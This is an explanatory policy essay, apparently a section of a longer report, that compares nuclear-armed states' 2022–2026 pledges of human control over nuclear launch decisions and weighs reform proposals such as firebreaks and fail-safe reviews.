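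The Trump administration's May 2026 report to the NPT conference kept the principle but changed the wording. It promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, and dropped the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". The new text makes no exception for emergencies, but one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it, while the 2022 text required a human at every critical step. The administration may not have intended to change the meaning. France's report to the same conference referred back to the 2022 paper.

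Russia told the conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The English is an unofficial machine translation, so its exact wording may be unreliable. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes another line in which Russia calls this approach "an immutable constant".

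In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A year later, China's white paper on arms control said that humans should take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Pakistan noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control" over nuclear decisions, said it supported the principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but this is more support for a principle than a promise about its own forces. However, it joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing a 2024 summit document from South Korea that repeats the wording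 of the 2022 paper.

The fact sheet lists nothing comparable from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to make promises about launching them. North Korea's 2022 law requires an automatic strike if the country's command system is in danger.

### Would a launch by silence comply?

A default-to-launch machine would break the American promises to keep a human "in the loop" if the phrase is read strictly, because a person who can only veto a launch is "on the loop". But that strict meaning comes from the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and governments have not agreed on a definition for nuclear use.

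The phrase "positive human actions" is harder to reconcile with a launch triggered by silence, but section 1638 still has two gaps. First, it covers the execution of a president's decision, not the decision itself. A machine could treat the president's silence as approval and send the order to missile crews, whose key turns would be positive human actions. Defenders of such a machine would have to argue that the president had decided in advance by switching it on. Second, the section covers only the use of AI, so it would not apply to a simple timer like the one in the 1961 Minuteman design.

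The 2022 joint paper requires human "involvement" in every critical action. Under a default-to-launch design, if the officer with the veto is dead or asleep, the machine fires with nobody involved. If the officer is awake and deliberately lets the countdown run out, a government lawyer could call that involvement. Whether the same launch violates the promise could therefore depend on why the officer didn't veto it.

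The human role promised in the American and joint texts also covers "informing" the decision. If crews carried out a launch that Lowther and McGiffin's proposed AI system had selected, no human would have been in the loop when the system informed the choice.

Promises of "control" are less restrictive. A leader who switches a system on and can still stop it has some control over the decision, though much less if the veto window lasts five seconds. Pakistan's word "meaningful" could exclude a window that short. China's white paper calls for control to prevent unauthorised actions, but an automatic response that the leadership had approved would be authorised. Russia's phrase "decisive role" is the least restrictive, since activating the system could count as one.

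In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended clearer wording, asking states to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". None of the seven states used that sentence in the statements above. It is clearer because a person normally has to act to authorise something. A government might still claim to have authorised a launch in advance, but it could not easily treat an unanswered telephone as authorisation.

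The table applies the test to each text. It also covers a second system, in which authority passes to a surviving crew who must act to launch, as in the better-supported account of Perimeter. The answers are interpretations of the wording, and no government has endorsed them. The last two rows cover a UN resolution and a summit understanding described below.

| Text | Key words | Machine launches unless vetoed | Authority passes to a surviving crew |
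|---|---|---|---|
| US, French and British paper, 2022 | "control and involvement" | Probably does not comply | Probably complies |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control" | Might comply | Doubtful if officers may decide |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "in the loop", all critical actions | Does not comply, in the strict sense | Unclear, refers only to the president's decisions |
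| US defence act, section 1638 | "positive human actions" | Does not comply | Unclear, for the same reason |
| US report to NPT conference, 2026 | "in the loop", "in all cases" | Does not comply, in the strict sense | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "human control over the decision" | Might comply | Complies |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "ultimate responsibility", human control | Might comply | Complies |
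| Russian report to NPT conference, 2026 | "decisive role" | Probably complies | Probably complies |
| Indian statement, 2026 | "under human control" | Might comply | Complies |
| Pakistani statement | "meaningful human control" | Only with a usable veto window | Complies |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | No autonomous initiation of decisions | Does not comply, if it uses AI | Might comply |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Human "involved", AI not "autonomous" | The two phrases conflict | Complies |

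### Passing authority to a bunker crew

Authority transfer passes most of these tests because a person still decides. But the American texts refer to the president's decisions, which raises the harder question of whether a particular person must decide. If the president died, an order from the lawful successor would still be a president's decision. Under Project Furtherance, though, a commander might have acted for a president who could not be found. That launch would comply only if the president's advance instructions counted as the decision.

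Britain's promise of political control "at all times" fits some letters of last resort better than others. If the letter orders the submarine's commander to retaliate, the prime minister has exercised political control in writing. If it tells the commander to use their own judgement, a naval officer decides whether to launch a nuclear attack, with no politician involved at that moment. Britain could say that choosing to delegate was itself political control, but that argument would also cover almost any other form of predelegation.

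Russia's statement is compatible with both accounts of Perimeter, so it doesn't help establish which is true. Three officers who chose whether to launch would clearly be exercising human judgement. If Blair was right and the equipment carries out the remaining steps automatically once activated, the leaders' decision to activate it could still count as the "decisive role".

### Votes at the United Nations

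In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

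That clause is the strictest of the texts in one respect, because a default-to-launch machine would violate it by starting the launch process, even if a human could veto the launch later. How the clause applies to Perimeter is less clear, since sensors would enable a launch decision but a crew would make it. The clause does not cover automatic systems that do not use AI.

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other opponents.

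Four of the six nuclear-armed states that voted against this resolution had themselves promised human control, so a vote against the resolution was not necessarily a vote against human control. The resolution goes further than their promises by covering whole command systems, asking states to put their policies into practice, and inviting them to report how they have done so. These additions may explain some of the opposition, but the vote totals cannot show each state's reasons.

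States seem more divided over the nuclear question than over military AI in general. On 6 November 2025, a month before the final vote, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the nuclear text by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions.

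General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, even when they use the word "demands". *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeated the call at a UN conference, urging nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warning about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

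### The Trump–Xi understanding

The United States and China have continued to discuss the subject directly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

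Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would be a major military action.

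The two phrases differ on whether a human veto is enough. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon is autonomous even if an operator can override it, so a ban on autonomy in that sense would rule out default-to-launch. But a person watching the countdown could still count as "involved". An agreed text might resolve this, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

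The new understanding covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement but is less precise. Unlike the 2024 statement, it doesn't name the decision that humans are to control.

### Promises that nobody can check

Other countries could use satellites to check a promise to limit missile launchers, but not a promise about whether a launch system fires or holds when nobody responds. The button and the officer may look the same in both designs, as they do at a Patriot console, and the difference may be one line of code.

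A state would have much the same trouble using inspections to prove that its automatic system was off as to prove that it was on. Inspectors watching an exercise would see how the crew behaved while in contact with their leaders, but would learn little about what would happen after that contact was lost.

States have done little to work on these problems together. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, says that the major nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on putting the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. The 2026 NPT conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus outcome. The original 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included the 2022 nuclear promise, but the version now in force leaves it out.

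Most of the promises are also national policies that a later government can change. The American policy has survived a change of administration, which is some evidence that it may last. Kimball still considers such policies inadequate and wants legislation and international agreements.

### Machine advice before a human decision

A president who gives a positive command may be acting on a machine's assessment. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the worst risks may come from this kind of influence rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

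Shanahan separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. AI can affect both, but most of the national promises concern authority. The American and joint texts go further by including the word "informing", but they do not specify which steps in preparing information are critical or how much a human must check. The UN resolution's preamble warns of misleading outputs and automation bias, but its demands do not set a standard for AI advice.

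Suppose, in the earlier decision tree, that an officer can be reached in 95% of false alarms, and that a convincing but mistaken assessment persuades half of those officers. Default-to-hold would then cause a false launch in 47.5% of false alarms, compared with 1.9% in the original example. Default-to-launch would cause one in 52.5%, even if every officer who doubted the alarm vetoed the launch in time. The figures are invented, but the gap between the defaults has shrunk to the 5% of false alarms in which nobody can be reached. A government could therefore keep its promise of a human in the loop and gain very little safety from it.

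Shanahan also warns of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The term suggests a machine that shapes what commanders believe about a situation, leaving them no independent view by which to judge its advice. Kimball describes a related danger, in which a president with little time receives a menu of responses devised by algorithms. The president would make the final choice, but would be less likely to think of options missing from the menu.

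The same technology could prevent false launches. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or notice that a sensor was faulty. Such checks might have helped in 1980, when a broken chip filled displays with false missiles. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, because that judgment depends on political and military context that the system may lack.

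A ban on all AI in warning systems would also prohibit software that helps people check whether an alarm is real. A better rule would distinguish that software from software that gives people only a conclusion.

### Why governments are cautious

Russia has given the most explicit reason for avoiding detailed commitments. In its December 2024 comments on military AI, it accepted human control as an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. It objected to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" for the same reason.

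The objection is partly right, because states could commit to "meaningful" control and mean anything from requiring a signed order to allowing five seconds for a veto. But that is a reason to negotiate definitions. Russia has generally preferred to set its own rules, and its term "decisive role" is no better defined than the phrases it rejects.

Secrecy is a stronger reason, because a government that published exactly who can order a launch, and what happens if they stop communicating, would tell an enemy whom to kill and which links to cut. The UN resolution allows for this secrecy in its request that states share their measures "without prejudice to national security". Some governments may also want enemies to remain uncertain, as Gower argues for the letters of last resort. A state can still promise that silence will never trigger a launch, because that promise doesn't reveal where its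 commanders are or how they communicate. But it would give up the chance to make an enemy fear an automatic response.

Military commanders also do not want to lose the advantages they see in AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. This explains caution about broad limits on AI, but it is not a reason to refuse a narrow rule about the default.

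### Proposals to make the promises work

Some proposals would build human control into the automated systems themselves. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends that the major nuclear-armed states commit to effective human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and hold technical talks on "firebreaks". These are automated barriers that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. In Kimball's July version, a firebreak would block any step leading to nuclear use unless a human approved it.

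A firebreak of that kind is effectively default-to-hold, and it would resolve the ambiguity in the word "control". Its value would depend on where it sat in the chain. A barrier just before the weapon would work the same way for a well-considered order as for one that a president gave after reading a false assessment.

Kimball would also keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, and would bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or for strikes during a nuclear war. Physical separation would be easier to inspect than software because an engineer can look for a cable. However, the system's owner could add a connection later, and even without one, a person could copy the algorithm's conclusion into a launch order.

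The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants independent fail-safe reviews within each country to cover AI throughout the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as the launch system. It argues that past reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as their designers intended. It also says that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

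Reviewers with access to secret plans could apply this section's test by going through the chain stage by stage and recording what happens if the person responsible does not answer. They could look for mistakes like the Patriot officer's in 2003, when an order to bring launchers to ready turned out to be a command to fire. A government could do this without a treaty and without showing its plans to an enemy. Foreign governments would have to take the results on trust, so a review would do more to prevent accidents than to reassure rivals.

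Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states give outsiders some information by reporting regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what safeguards they have adopted. The group could start by asking each state to define "human control", which would at least expose differences that the present wording hides. States could still lie or leave things out.

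Shanahan called the 2024 Biden–Xi statement an important starting point and hoped that Trump and Xi would begin turning it into concrete measures to reduce risk. Their November understanding has not yet done so. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published that month, likewise argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

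Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would give people more time to question a machine's assessment, which a promise of human control cannot do by itself. States that fear decapitation will be reluctant to wait, or to accept a firebreak, if they think their weapons would be useless once their leaders were dead. But a rule requiring human approval is compatible with authority transfer, as long as the surviving crew must act before any weapon is fired.
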